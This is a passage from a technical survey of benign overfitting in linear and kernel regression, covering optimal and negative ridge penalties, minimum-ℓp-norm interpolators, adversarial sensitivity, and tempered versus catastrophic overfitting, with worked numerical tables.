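A shift can therefore help as well as harm. New inputs with less variation in the tail, such as cleaner measurements, reduce the cost of overfitting. More variation in the tail raises it, and also exposes parts of the target that barely affected the training labels. In general, the tail contributes about

σ²n Σ_{i>k} λᵢλ̃ᵢ/T_k²

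to the error from noise, which is the earlier σ²n/R_k when the two covariances are equal.

A curved relationship adds another difficulty because the best linear predictor depends on the distribution of the inputs, so a fit that is right for one range can be wrong for another. For Shamir's label exp(x₁), the best weight on x₁ is 1.10 when x₁ is uniform between −1 and 1, and 1.46 when it is uniform between −2 and 2.

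Adversarial changes are a harsher test. Someone who knows θ̂ adds a vector δ of length at most ρ to a new input to change the prediction as much as possible. The prediction changes by δᵀθ̂, which is largest when δ points along θ̂, so it can move by up to ρ‖θ̂‖.

In the worked example, let σ² = 1 and let the target have length 1 in the top directions. The fitted vector has length about 3.3, mostly from the tail parameters that absorb the noise. A typical input has length about 10.5. Changing the input by a vector of length 1 can move the prediction by about 3.3, whereas the true value xᵀθ* can move by at most 1. A random change of the same length typically moves the prediction by about 0.01, which is why ordinary test data do not reveal this sensitivity.

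More data or a better spectrum cannot remove this problem while overfitting stays benign, provided that the top eigenvalues stay bounded and the target keeps a fixed null risk. Recovering the target then requires the implicit penalty per example, T_k/n, to go to zero. But the tail parameters that absorb the noise have a squared length of about

σ² / (T_k/n),

which then grows without limit. With a top eigenvalue of 1, keeping 90% of a top parameter gives the tail parameters a squared length of roughly 9σ², and keeping 99% gives roughly 99σ². An ever smaller alteration is then enough to change the prediction by a given amount, even as the average error on unaltered inputs goes to zero.

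## Is fitting the training data exactly ever better than regularising?

Minimum-norm interpolation is the limit of ridge regression as the penalty λ falls to zero, so it is the better choice only if no positive penalty gives a lower expected error. With isotropic features and noisy labels, some positive penalty always gives a lower expected error.

### The case for a penalty

For isotropic Gaussian features, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, write the expected excess risk of ridge regression as the average of

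Σ (λ²‖θ*‖²/d + σ²sᵢ²)/(sᵢ² + λ)².

The sum runs over d perpendicular directions in parameter space, and sᵢ is the singular value of X along direction i, or zero in the null space. The first part of the numerator comes from shrinking the target and the second from fitting noise. The derivative of each term has the sign of λ‖θ*‖²/d − σ² wherever sᵢ > 0, so all these terms fall until

λ = dσ²/‖θ*‖²

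and rise afterwards. The best penalty is therefore the same for any number of examples, and it is positive whenever there is noise.

At this penalty the sum simplifies to Σ σ²/(sᵢ² + λ). No term can exceed σ²/λ, however small its singular value, so the total never exceeds the null risk and the double-descent peak disappears. Adding an example cannot lower any singular value, so more data never raise the expected error.

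The table uses a setting from the same paper, with d = 500, ‖θ*‖ = 1 and σ² = 0.25. The null risk is 1 and the best penalty is 125. The ridge column comes from the approximation used earlier for benign spectra.

| Examples | Excess risk with no penalty | Excess risk with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 450 | 2.40 | 0.43 |
| 500 | infinite | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

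Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that larger models never do worse under the best penalty if each model uses a random projection of a fixed set of isotropic features. In their experiments, tuned penalties largely removed the peak for five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, though the best penalty varied with network width. *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon, Karkada and colleagues, 2023) extends both monotonicity results to any covariance, using an approximate error formula that treats the features as Gaussian.

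Even with the best ridge penalty, more data can increase the expected error when the noise differs between inputs. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a problem with two features, where each example has only one nonzero feature. In 98% of examples it is the first, and the label is exactly 1. In the other 2% it is the second, and the label is +20 or −20 at random. With the best penalty for each sample size, the expected error rises from below 8.157 with one training example to above 8.179 with two. The noisy feature needs a large penalty and the clean one a small penalty, but ridge regression applies the same penalty to both.

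Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, consider features with unequal variances and a target that points in a random direction. If the target's expected squared length is α², the best penalty is dσ²/α² for any feature covariance, as n and d grow in proportion. This is the Bayesian penalty σ²/τ² from earlier, since each parameter has variance τ² = α²/d. Hastie and colleagues also find that the best penalty is positive for randomly oriented targets. With noisy labels, an exact fit can therefore be best only if the target favours some directions over others.

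### Real data on which no positive penalty helps

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, found such a case in data from the livers of 64 rats. They used the activity of 3,116 genes to predict ten clinical measurements, and estimated the error for each ridge penalty by cross-validation. With 50 randomly chosen genes, a positive penalty was clearly best. With all the genes, the smallest penalty they tried was best for five of the ten measurements, and a penalty close to zero was nearly as good as the best one for four others. These error estimates are rough because there were only 64 animals, but Kobak and colleagues report the same pattern in other genomic datasets.

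One explanation is that the implicit ridge penalty from the tail of the covariance spectrum can exceed the optimal penalty. Adding an explicit penalty then increases the excess, whereas a negative λ in the ridge formula can help by cancelling part of the implicit penalty.

A negative penalty makes the fit overshoot the training labels rather than match them exactly, which offsets some of the shrinkage at new inputs. In the earlier example with x = (2, 1) and y = 5, the ridge solution is (2, 1) multiplied by 5/(5 + λ). Setting λ = −1 gives (2.5, 1.25), which predicts 6.25 for a label of 5. When the best penalty is negative, interpolation may beat every positive penalty and still do worse than the negative one.

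Kobak and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation with 64 examples and 1,000 weakly correlated features, all equally relevant. The covariance has one eigenvalue of 101 and 999 eigenvalues of 1. The target lies along the direction with eigenvalue 101, and the signal variance is ten times the noise variance. The best penalty was −150, whereas it would be +100 with uncorrelated features and the same signal-to-noise ratio. By the approximation used above, going below zero lowers the excess risk only slightly, from about 0.257σ² to 0.243σ².

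They also predicted the numerical value of MNIST digits, using 64 training images and 2,000 random features. In 80 of 100 training sets, XXᵀ had no eigenvalue below 100, and the best penalty was about −80. In the other 20, the error became very large at some negative penalties. The ridge formula divides by the eigenvalues of XXᵀ + λI, and a negative λ, unlike a positive one, can bring one of these close to zero.

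### Conditions for a negative best penalty

Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, work out when this happens as n and d grow in proportion, with d > n and all eigenvalues between two positive constants. The noise part of the error always falls as the penalty rises. The effect on the bias depends on how the target's squared parameters vary with the eigenvalues:

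- If they are larger on average along high-variance directions, a positive penalty only adds bias, and the best penalty without noise is negative.
- If they are larger along low-variance directions, the best penalty is positive even without noise.
- If they are unrelated to the eigenvalues, the best penalty is the noise variance divided by the average squared parameter, so it is zero without noise.

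For example, take 1,000 noiseless examples and 2,000 directions, 1,500 with variance 1 and 500 with variance 5. If the squared parameters are five times as large along the high-variance directions, the best penalty is about −100, which lowers the excess risk from 18.4% to 17.9% of the null risk. If the squared parameters are five times as large along the low-variance directions, the best penalty is about 115, which lowers the excess risk from 61.2% to 60.8%.

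In the first case, the best penalty changes from negative to positive once the noise variance exceeds about 2% of the null risk. Wu and Xu find that the best penalty stays negative at higher noise levels as d/n grows. This is consistent with the simulation by Kobak and colleagues, where d/n was about 16 and the noise variance was 10% of the null risk. With fewer parameters than examples, the best penalty is never negative.

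Tsigler and Bartlett reach a similar conclusion for spectra that drop sharply to a long plateau. If the tail sum is far larger than nλ_{k+1}, subtracting part of it can reduce the bias without bringing any eigenvalue of the tail matrix near zero. The conclusion also requires a high signal-to-noise ratio and a number of large eigenvalues that is small compared with n.

The spectrum with ten eigenvalues of 1 and 100,000 of 0.001 has this shape. With 1,000 examples, the implicit penalty is 100, and an explicit penalty of −50 cancels half of it. For a target of length 1 in the top ten directions, this lowers the bias from 0.0084 to 0.0022 but raises the error from noise from 0.018σ² to 0.053σ². The excess risk therefore falls by about two thirds when σ² = 0.01, from 0.0086 to 0.0028, but doubles when σ² = 1, from 0.027 to 0.055.

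In *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution*, Tsigler et al. (2025) find that for classification with no flipped training labels, increasing the ridge penalty either has no effect or does harm, depending on the regime.

### Fitting far below the noise level

A positive best penalty does not mean that the analyst should leave all the noise unfitted. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, ask how large the training error can be before prediction suffers. They assume that

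- n and d grow in proportion, with d > n.
- The features are independent with equal variances, or linear combinations of such features whose covariance eigenvalues stay within a fixed ratio of one another.
- The target has no preferred direction and an expected squared length of 1.
- The estimator is linear in the labels. If the target and noise are Gaussian, the result covers essentially any estimator.

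For isotropic features and small σ², optimal prediction requires a mean squared training error of no more than about

σ⁴/(σ² + 1 − n/d).

With σ² = 0.01 and d = 2n, this threshold is about 0.0002, or 2% of the noise variance. It is low because the best ridge penalty, dσ², is small compared with the eigenvalues of XXᵀ, which average d. Ridge regression then leaves a residual of roughly σ² times each label, so the squared residual is of order σ⁴.

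The table compares three fits in this example, where the null risk is 1.

| Fit | Training error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0 | 0.5100 |
| Best ridge penalty | 0.0002 | 0.5096 |
| Ridge penalty that leaves a training error of σ² | 0.01 | 0.521 |

Stopping when the training error reaches the noise level, as the textbook warning might suggest, works less well here than fitting the training data exactly. Exact interpolation still does slightly worse than using the best penalty, and Cheng and colleagues show that this gap is of order σ⁴. All three fits miss about half of the signal, so the choice between them matters much less than having more data or better features.

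This result requires low noise. With σ² = 1, the best ridge fit has a training error of 0.56 and an excess risk of 0.78, about half the minimum-norm fit's 1.5. The bounds also become uninformative when the eigenvalues decay towards zero, as those of common kernels do.

### Power-law spectra and targets

Simon and colleagues assume that the eigenvalues λᵢ fall as i^(−α), with α > 1, and that direction i contributes i^(−β) to the null risk, with β between 1 and 2α + 1. Since this contribution is λᵢθᵢ*², the squared parameters θᵢ*² vary as i^(α−β). When β > α, they are larger along high-variance directions, the condition that favours a negative penalty in Wu and Xu's analysis.

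To compare the noise with what the fit has yet to learn, Simon and colleagues divide σ² by the test error that the interpolator would have with noiseless labels. Call this ratio ρ. As n grows with ρ fixed, the best non-negative penalty leaves a training error that is a vanishing fraction of the test error if and only if

ρ ≤ (β − α)/(α(α − 1)).

For α = 1.5 and β = 2, the limit is two thirds. Below it, leaving more training error raises the test error, by at least 6% if the penalty makes the training error half of the test error. The paper calls this need to fit the training data closely "obligatory" overfitting, as opposed to benign overfitting. Even if β is slightly below α, the best fit stays close to the labels. With α = 1.5, β = 1.4 and no noise, the best fit's training error is about 2% of its test error.

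The assumption that ρ stays fixed is disputable, because the noise in real labels does not shrink as the dataset grows. Simon and colleagues reply that any real experiment has a finite n and therefore some finite ρ. Their formula gives the sample size above which a positive penalty is best. For α = 1.5 and β = 2, the null risk is about 1.64, the noiseless test error is about 2.9/n, and the change happens when ρ reaches two thirds. That takes about 2,000 examples with σ² = 0.001 and about 200 with σ² = 0.01. An exact fit can therefore be best for a small dataset but not for a larger sample from the same population.

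Experiments tested the theory on four image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a kernel derived from an infinitely wide convolutional network. Without added noise, test error was lowest when training error was close to zero. With enough noise added to the labels, a less exact fit was best. The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones after one vertical adjustment to each curve. This is good evidence that nearly exact fits suit this kernel and these datasets, whose labels contain very little noise.

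### What the best penalty depends on

The results differ because they make different assumptions about the noise, the spectrum and the target.

| Label noise | Spectrum | Target | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any positive amount | Isotropic | Any | dσ²/‖θ*‖² |
| Any positive amount | Any | No preferred direction | dσ²/α², where α² is the expected squared length |
| None or very low | Unequal eigenvalues | Larger parameters along high-variance directions | Negative |
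| None | Unequal eigenvalues | Larger parameters along low-variance directions | Positive |
| Low | A few large eigenvalues, then a long plateau | In the top directions | Negative |
| ρ below the limit | Power law | β > α | Zero, or negative if the analyst allows it |
| Fixed while n grows | Power law | Any | Positive once n is large |

The target column matters because using the ordinary norm amounts to assuming that all parameters have the same prior variance. Wu and Xu also let the penalty's weight vary across the eigenvectors of Σ. The best weights are inversely proportional to the target's mean squared parameter along each eigenvector. With these weights, the best penalty is proportional to σ², so it is never negative. In the noiseless example with 2,000 directions and larger parameters along the high-variance ones, the exact fit that minimises this weighted norm has an excess risk of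 12.9% of the null risk, compared with 17.9% for the best negative penalty on the ordinary norm. A negative optimum is therefore a sign of a poorly chosen norm, and correcting the norm can help far more than tuning the penalty.

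## What changes when a different norm is minimised?

Weights on the squared norm let an analyst favour particular directions, but only ones chosen in advance. The belief that a few unknown features matter calls for a different norm, usually the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the parameters. It belongs to the family of ℓp norms,

‖θ‖_p = (Σ |θ_j|^p)^(1/p),

in which p = 2 gives the Euclidean norm and p = ∞ stands for the largest absolute value.

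These norms also correspond to priors. If the parameters are independent with density proportional to exp(−|θ_j|/b) for some b > 0, the most probable exact fit to noiseless labels is the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm. Because this density is not Gaussian, that fit is generally not the posterior mean, so unlike the Euclidean fit, it generally doesn't minimise the average squared error under its own prior.

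### Why the ℓ1 fit contains zeros

In the example with x = (2, 1) and y = 5, the exact fits lie on the line 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 5. The vectors of a given norm form a shape that grows as the norm increases, and the minimum-norm fit is the point where this shape first touches the line. For the Euclidean norm the shape is a circle, which touches the line at (2, 1). For the ℓ1 norm it is a diamond with its corners on the axes, which first touches the line at the corner (2.5, 0).

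| Norm | Smallest exact fit |
|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (2.5, 0) |
| ℓ1.1 | (2.499, 0.002) |
| ℓ1.5 | (2.22, 0.56) |
| ℓ2 | (2, 1) |
| ℓ∞ | (1.67, 1.67) |

For finite p above 1, each fitted parameter is proportional to x_j^(1/(p−1)), so a smaller p puts a larger share of the weight on the larger feature.

With n examples, there is always a minimum-ℓ1 fit with at most n nonzero parameters. If a fit has more than n, some null-space vector v is nonzero only at those positions. Adding or subtracting a small multiple of v keeps the fit exact and changes the ℓ1 norm linearly, so at least one of the two does not increase the norm. Continuing in that direction eventually brings a parameter to zero.

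Minimum-ℓ1 interpolation is not rotation-invariant, so the earlier lower bounds do not apply to it. With isotropic Gaussian features and no noise, it exactly recovers a target with s nonzero parameters out of d from a number of examples proportional to s ln(d/s).

The preference can also be wrong. If the true parameters in the example are (0, 5), the squared parameter error is 31.25 for the ℓ1 fit and 20 for the Euclidean one. The choice of units still matters, because recording the second feature in units that make its values four times as large moves all of the ℓ1 fit's weight to that feature.

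### Few features absorb noise badly

When the features are isotropic and the target is zero, so that the labels are pure noise, the excess risk is the squared Euclidean length of the fitted coefficient vector. This length is large when the fit uses only n features.

*Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* proves this for "parsimonious" interpolators, whose n largest parameters account for at least a fixed fraction of the labels' squared length. This class includes the minimum-ℓ1 fit and orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one feature at a time, always the one most correlated with the remaining residuals. Both put all of the noise into n features. If S is the chosen set, then θ̂_S = X_S⁻¹ε, and so

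‖θ̂_S‖² ≥ ‖ε‖² / (largest eigenvalue of X_S X_Sᵀ).

For Gaussian features and a set chosen in advance, this eigenvalue is about 4n. Searching over all sets of n features can raise it to at most about 4n(1 + √ln(d/n))². Since ‖ε‖² is about nσ², the excess risk is at least about

σ² / [4(1 + √ln(d/n))²].

The theorem as printed has 4 ln(d/n) in the denominator, but its proof supports this only up to a constant factor. A fit that uses all d features has eigenvalues near d instead, which gives the lowest possible error from fitting noise, σ²n/d.

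For isotropic Gaussian features and a sufficiently sparse target, Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2022) showed that the excess risk is σ²/ln(d/n), up to a factor that approaches 1 as d/n grows. This disproved other researchers' conjecture that the error never goes to zero. Ju, Lin and Liu (2020) had earlier proved an upper bound of order σ², which does not shrink as d/n grows. The table uses n = 1,000.

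| Features d | Minimum-ℓ1 fit, σ²/ln(d/n) | Best interpolator, σ²n/d |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.43σ² | 0.1σ² |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14σ² | 0.001σ² |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.07σ² | 0.000001σ² |

Halving the ℓ1 error requires squaring the ratio d/n. If d grows exponentially with n, the error falls as fast as 1/n, but there are then too many features to identify even a sparse target.

Kur and Pathak (2026) derive the rate geometrically in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*. Each feature's n training values define a point, which has a mirror image through the origin. The ℓ1 norm of the fit is the factor by which the smallest convex shape containing all 2d points must grow to reach the noise vector ε. The noise vector then lies on a flat face of the enlarged shape, and the n corners of that face correspond to the features that the fit uses.

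For σ² = 1, the calculation has three steps:

1. The shape is close to a ball of radius √(2 ln(d/n)) and the noise has length about √n, so the ℓ1 norm of the fit is about √(n/(2 ln(d/n))).
2. Dividing the absolute parameters by this norm gives n weights that sum to 1. They behave like a random point on the face, for which the squared weights sum to about 2/n.
3. The squared Euclidean length is therefore about n/(2 ln(d/n)) × 2/n = 1/ln(d/n).

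Their theorem adds a correction of ln ln(d/n)/(2 ln²(d/n)), which raises the middle entry in the table from 0.14σ² to about 0.17σ². The theorem holds for targets with up to about n/ln(d/n)^C nonzero parameters, for some constant C. The proof depends on an exact formula for the faces that is specific to Gaussian features.

### Recovering the signal before fitting the noise

The ℓ1 norm finds sparse signals and the Euclidean norm spreads noise, so *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* proposes a hybrid interpolator that uses each for one step. The first step estimates the sparse target with a method that need not fit the labels exactly. The second adds the shortest vector that fits the residuals, just as the minimum-norm fit corrects the ridge estimate. If θ̃ is the first estimate, the final parameter error is

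θ̂ − θ* = Π(θ̃ − θ*) + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε.

The first term lies in the null space of X and the second is perpendicular to it, so for isotropic features the excess risk is the sum of their squared lengths. This sum is at most the excess risk of θ̃ plus the smallest excess risk that fitting the noise can cause.

A well-tuned ℓ1 penalty gives a first-step error of order σ²s ln d/n. With n = 1,000, d = 1,000,000 and one relevant feature, this is about 0.014σ², ignoring the constant factor, and the second step adds about 0.001σ². The minimum-ℓ1 interpolator's error is roughly ten times as large.

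If the first estimate is good, the second step makes predictions slightly worse. It reduces the error of θ̃ by about ‖X(θ̃ − θ*)‖²/d but adds about ‖ε‖²/d, which is larger because a good estimate's errors on the training inputs are well below the noise level. The hybrid still shows that an exact fit can be nearly harmless with isotropic features, even when the analyst does not know which few features matter.

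### Norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2

A single norm can also compromise between the two. Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias*, study the minimum-ℓp fit for p between 1 and 2, with isotropic Gaussian features, noise of constant variance and one relevant feature. With q = p/(p − 1), they show that the excess risk is governed by the larger of

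σ^(4−2p) q^p d^(2p−2)/n^p and σ²n/d.

The first term comes from shrinking the relevant parameter. The second comes from fitting the noise, and in the upper bound it has an extra factor that grows exponentially in q. Lowering p towards 1 therefore reduces the shrinkage but concentrates the noise.

The table shows both effects for n = 1,000, d = 1,000,000, σ² = 1 and a relevant parameter of 1, so the null risk is 1. The figures come from a standard large-sample approximation for Gaussian features.

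| p | Error in the relevant parameter | Error in all the others | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.154 | 0.17 |
| 1.1 | 0.039 | 0.024 | 0.06 |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.005 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.002 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

The best p is close to 1, but p = 1 itself is almost three times as bad as p = 1.1.

If d = n², the theorem implies that the error falls to zero for any fixed p between 1 and 4/3. At p = 1.1 the error falls roughly as n^(−0.7), and if p approaches 1 slowly enough as d grows, the rate comes within logarithmic factors of 1/n. However, the theorem requires p to exceed 1 by at least a constant divided by ln ln d. If that constant were 1, the theorem would cover only p above 1.38 for a million features, so the evidence for smaller p at realistic sizes comes from approximations and experiments.

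In simulations by Donhauser and colleagues with n = 100 and d = 5,000, an intermediate p had the lowest error when labels were noisy, and p = 1 was best without noise. They found the same pattern in classification on synthetic data and on leukaemia data with 7,070 features from 72 patients. On the leukaemia data, p = 1 was best with the original labels, and an intermediate p was best after they flipped some labels at random. Each split left only seven patients for testing, although they averaged the results over 100 splits.

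They also tried kernels derived from convolutional networks on 500 MNIST images. The shallowest kernel did best on the original labels, and one of medium depth did best with added label noise. They interpret depth as weakening the kernel's inductive bias, so the experiment is at most an analogy to changing p. They recommend regularisation over any interpolator for noisy data in practice.

### Bounding the error of interpolators only

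When there is no formula for the minimum-norm interpolator, the classical approach is to bound the gap between test and training error uniformly over all predictors whose norm is no larger than the interpolator's, but such a bound is useless here.

When the spectrum has a few large eigenvalues and a long tail, and overfitting is benign, the tail parameters that absorb the noise have a very large norm. Changing a top parameter just enough to add 3σ² to the test error raises the typical training residual from σ to 2σ. A tail vector with about the same norm as the interpolator's can reduce those residuals to σ. The resulting predictor has about the same norm as the interpolator, a test error of 4σ² and a training error of σ². Any uniform bound on the gap between test and training error must therefore be at least 3σ², although the interpolator's own test error is only about σ². Larger changes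 to the top parameter force the bound higher.

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) showed that this approach fails in an example where the minimum-norm interpolator converges to the target. They proposed a uniform bound that covers only the interpolators within the norm limit. The altered predictor above is then excluded, because fitting the labels exactly would require a much longer tail vector. If a predictor's top parameters add E to the test error, its tail must supply residuals of squared size σ² + E, which takes a squared length of about n(σ² + E)/T_k. An interpolator with norm at most B therefore satisfies, approximately,

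σ² + E ≤ B²T_k/n.

In the example with ten eigenvalues of 1 and 100,000 of 0.001, T_k is 100 and n is 1,000. With σ² = 1 and a target of length 1 in the top directions, some exact fit has a squared length of about 11, so B² = 11 is enough. The bound on the test error is then 1.1, close to the actual value of about 1.03.

Koehler and colleagues (2021) extended this argument to any norm for Gaussian features. They replace T_k with the square of the tail features' average dual norm. (The dual norm of x is the largest value of xᵀθ over parameter vectors of norm 1, which for an ℓp norm is the ℓq norm of x.) As Adamczak and colleagues summarise their conditions, overfitting is benign if some split of the covariance has these properties:

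- The number of top directions is small compared with n.
- The target's norm times the tail's average dual norm is small compared with √n, so fitting the signal is cheap compared with fitting the noise.
- The tail parameters that absorb the noise barely affect new predictions.

The proof uses the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, which replaces a problem about a random matrix with an easier one about random vectors. For ℓp norms, the general bound is loose, giving an error no better than order n^(−1/4). Donhauser and colleagues needed a finer version of the argument to get close to 1/n.

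### Features that are not Gaussian

Three papers from 2026 extend the theory beyond Gaussian features. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* assumes independent features and noise with subgaussian tails, and a target that uses only a signal block S. The other features form a noise block N, in which each has variance s². For any fixed p above 1, including p = ∞, overfitting is benign when, apart from logarithmic factors and a mild condition on the signal block,

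s²|N|^(2/q)|S|^(max(2/p−1, 0)) ≪ n ≪ |N|^(min(2/q, 1)).

The first inequality keeps the signal from leaking into the noise block, and the second ensures there are enough features to spread the noise across. The table shows what they require for n = 1,000 and one signal feature.

| p | Noise features, well above | Variance s² with a million noise features, well below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | Too few features |
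| 1.5 | 32,000 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| ∞ | 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ |

The case p = ∞ is of practical interest because Adam selects this kind of fit in some regimes.

The proof compares the norms needed to fit different residuals. Let z be the residuals that the signal block leaves. By convex duality, the smallest norm with which the noise block can fit z is the largest value of λᵀz over vectors λ for which X_Nᵀλ has dual norm at most 1. Each entry of X_Nᵀλ is a sum over the training examples, so by the central limit theorem it is nearly Gaussian unless a few examples dominate λ. The smallest norm then depends almost entirely on the Euclidean length of z, so minimising it amounts to least squares on the signal block, whatever the original norm. A more general theorem covers any norm for which this approximation holds.

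The approximation can fail for p = 1. In a counterexample from the same paper, the noise features take the values s and −s at random, and there are more than 2n·2ⁿ features. With high probability, the features then include every pattern of signs across the training examples. The smallest ℓ1 norm that fits z is therefore its largest absolute entry divided by s, so the most extreme residuals determine the signal parameter. If one label has an error of M and the rest have almost none, least squares would shift the parameter by about M/n, but minimising the largest residual shifts it by about M/2.

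For a suitable noise distribution and a target of zero, the excess risk is at least σ² ln n/9 with probability at least 1/5, whereas Gaussian features with the same covariance would give benign overfitting. The positive ℓ1 theorems therefore do not hold for all well-behaved features. The construction is extreme, however, because it needs about 42 million features for 20 examples and the noise distribution must be chosen to suit the sample size.

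Adamczak and colleagues prove upper bounds for every finite p above 1 without requiring the target to have exactly one nonzero parameter. As in the Euclidean theory, they divide the feature space into one part that estimates the target and another that absorbs noise. Their theorems cover features that satisfy a concentration property for convex functions, satisfy mild moment conditions, or have log-concave densities. They replace the Gaussian minimax theorem with versions of the Dvoretzky–Milman theorem, which shows that random low-dimensional sections of many high-dimensional convex shapes are nearly round. They give sufficient conditions for benign overfitting but do not show that these are necessary.

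Mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent, can find minimum-ℓp fits without an added penalty when p is between 1 and 2. It converges to the minimum-ℓp fit if it starts from zero and uses ½‖θ‖_p² as its potential function.

### Similar norms with different errors

The condition for general ℓp norms in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* never holds for isotropic features when p is below 2, because its two inequalities contradict each other when s² = 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Kur and Bizeul (2026) prove in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* that overfitting can still be benign in this case. They extend the ℓp rates for targets with a few nonzero parameters from Gaussian features to independent, symmetric subgaussian ones, such as random values of +1 and −1. Their range of p starts closer to 1 than the earlier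 range did, at 1 plus a constant over ln d, but their noise bound for non-Gaussian features is weaker near that end.

Banach spaces are complete spaces with a norm, which need not come from an inner product. The property that Kur and Bizeul use is 2-uniform convexity, which requires some t > 0 such that, for all f and g,

‖(f + g)/2‖² + t‖(f − g)/2‖² ≤ (‖f‖² + ‖g‖²)/2.

The midpoint of two different vectors of equal norm must therefore be shorter than either by a definite amount. The Euclidean norm has t = 1. For ℓp norms with p between 1 and 2, t is proportional to p − 1, and for ℓ1 no positive t works. Kur and Bizeul bound the error from distorting the signal in terms of t, and the bound gets worse as t approaches zero. Bounding the error from fitting noise needs a separate argument that uses the specific form of the ℓp norm.

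They also show that two norms can agree within a constant factor on every vector and still produce interpolators with very different errors. If d is at least n^(1+γ) for some γ > 0, and p = 1 + C/ln d for a large enough constant C, the ℓ1 and ℓp norms differ by at most a constant factor. For example, with a million features, the ℓ1 and ℓ1.1 norms of any vector differ by a factor of at most about 3.5. When the target is zero, the error of the minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator falls only as 1/ln(d/n), but the error of the minimum-ℓp-norm interpolator falls as a power of n. Knowing an interpolator's norm only up to a constant factor is therefore not enough to tell whether it overfits badly.

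The same is true of the smoothness norms whose interpolators fail in fixed dimension. Kur and Bizeul note that allowing narrow spikes, much as Haas and colleagues did, can let such an interpolator achieve the best possible rate while changing the norm by at most a constant factor.

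## Do real data and trained neural networks meet the conditions?

For overfitting to be benign, the directions that absorb the noise must far outnumber the examples. Common kernels on ordinary data stop meeting this requirement as the dataset grows. Fitting noisy labels exactly then adds test error that does not vanish with more data, though the increase is usually limited.

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) called this middle case "tempered" overfitting in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*. They classify a learning method by its expected test error as n grows while the data distribution stays fixed. In regression with noisy labels, overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value, tempered if it approaches a higher but finite value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. In classification with K equally common classes, overfitting is catastrophic if the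 error approaches 1 − 1/K, the error rate of guessing.

Because the distribution stays fixed, the classification describes what happens when an analyst collects more data from one source.

### The cost of a power-law spectrum

Suppose that λ_k = k^(−α) with α > 1. In the approximation used for benign spectra, κ solves

Σ 1/(1 + κk^α) = n,

and the noise adds σ²D/(n − D) to the excess risk, where D is the sum of the squares of the same terms. When n is large, κ is small and integrals can replace both sums. Substituting k = κ^(−1/α)u takes the same factor out of each, so D/n is the integral of 1/(1 + u^α)² divided by the integral of 1/(1 + u^α), both from zero to infinity. The ratio follows from the derivative

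d/du [u/(1 + u^α)] = (1 − α)/(1 + u^α) + α/(1 + u^α)².

The function in square brackets is zero at both ends of the range, so the right-hand side integrates to zero. Hence D/n = (α − 1)/α, which gives the lasting error mentioned earlier:

σ²D/(n − D) = (α − 1)σ².

This does not depend on n. With ten times as many examples, there is ten times as much noise to absorb, but κ also falls, so the fit picks up noise along ten times as many directions. The bias does go to zero if the target has no component in directions where the data do not vary.

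If the eigenvalues instead fall exponentially, as exp(−k/τ), only about τ directions are partly fitted at any sample size n. So n − D stays near τ, and the noise adds about σ²(n − τ)/τ.

| Eigenvalues | Added by noise, n = 100 | Added by noise, n = 10,000 | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| k^(−1.1) | 0.09σ² | 0.10σ² | Tempered |
| k^(−2) | 0.99σ² | 1.00σ² | Tempered |
| exp(−k/10) | 9σ² | 999σ² | Catastrophic |

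Mallinar and colleagues use the same approximation to prove that overfitting is catastrophic whenever the eigenvalues decay at least as fast as k^(−ln k). A fixed positive ridge penalty makes fitting benign for all these spectra, but the model then no longer fits the training data exactly.

The approximation came from statistical physics and at first had no rigorous proof. Montanari's lecture slides *Overparametrized models* (2025) describe a 2022 theorem by Chen Cheng and Montanari that the approximation holds up to a small relative error when the features are sufficiently well behaved, for instance independent with light tails. The slides also show simulations with α = 1.3, 1.5 and 2 in which the variance does not fall as n grows to 500.

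### Which kernels have such spectra?

For inputs with q coordinates, the Laplace kernel has α = 1 + 1/q, so its lasting error is σ²/q. In ten dimensions, this is a tenth of the noise variance. The result agrees with the earlier proofs that the kernel is inconsistent in any fixed dimension, and also shows that the lasting error is limited.

The constant is less reliable than the classification. In one dimension, the formula gives σ², but the earlier direct calculation gave two thirds of σ² for closely spaced inputs. The formula treats the kernel's features as random Gaussians, which they are not in one dimension.

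The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall much faster, roughly as exp(−k^(2/q)), so it overfits catastrophically without a penalty. Mallinar and colleagues know of no familiar kernel whose eigenvalues fall slowly enough for benign overfitting in a fixed dimension.

*Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that power laws are also a common assumption in research on scaling laws, which describe how error falls with more data and computing power. But assuming a power law doesn't show that real data follow one. Even a rough measurement of the spectrum might not show whether the conditions hold, because Imanov and colleagues' result on small changes to the tail means that two spectra can look almost identical and still spread noise very differently.

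### Experiments with kernels

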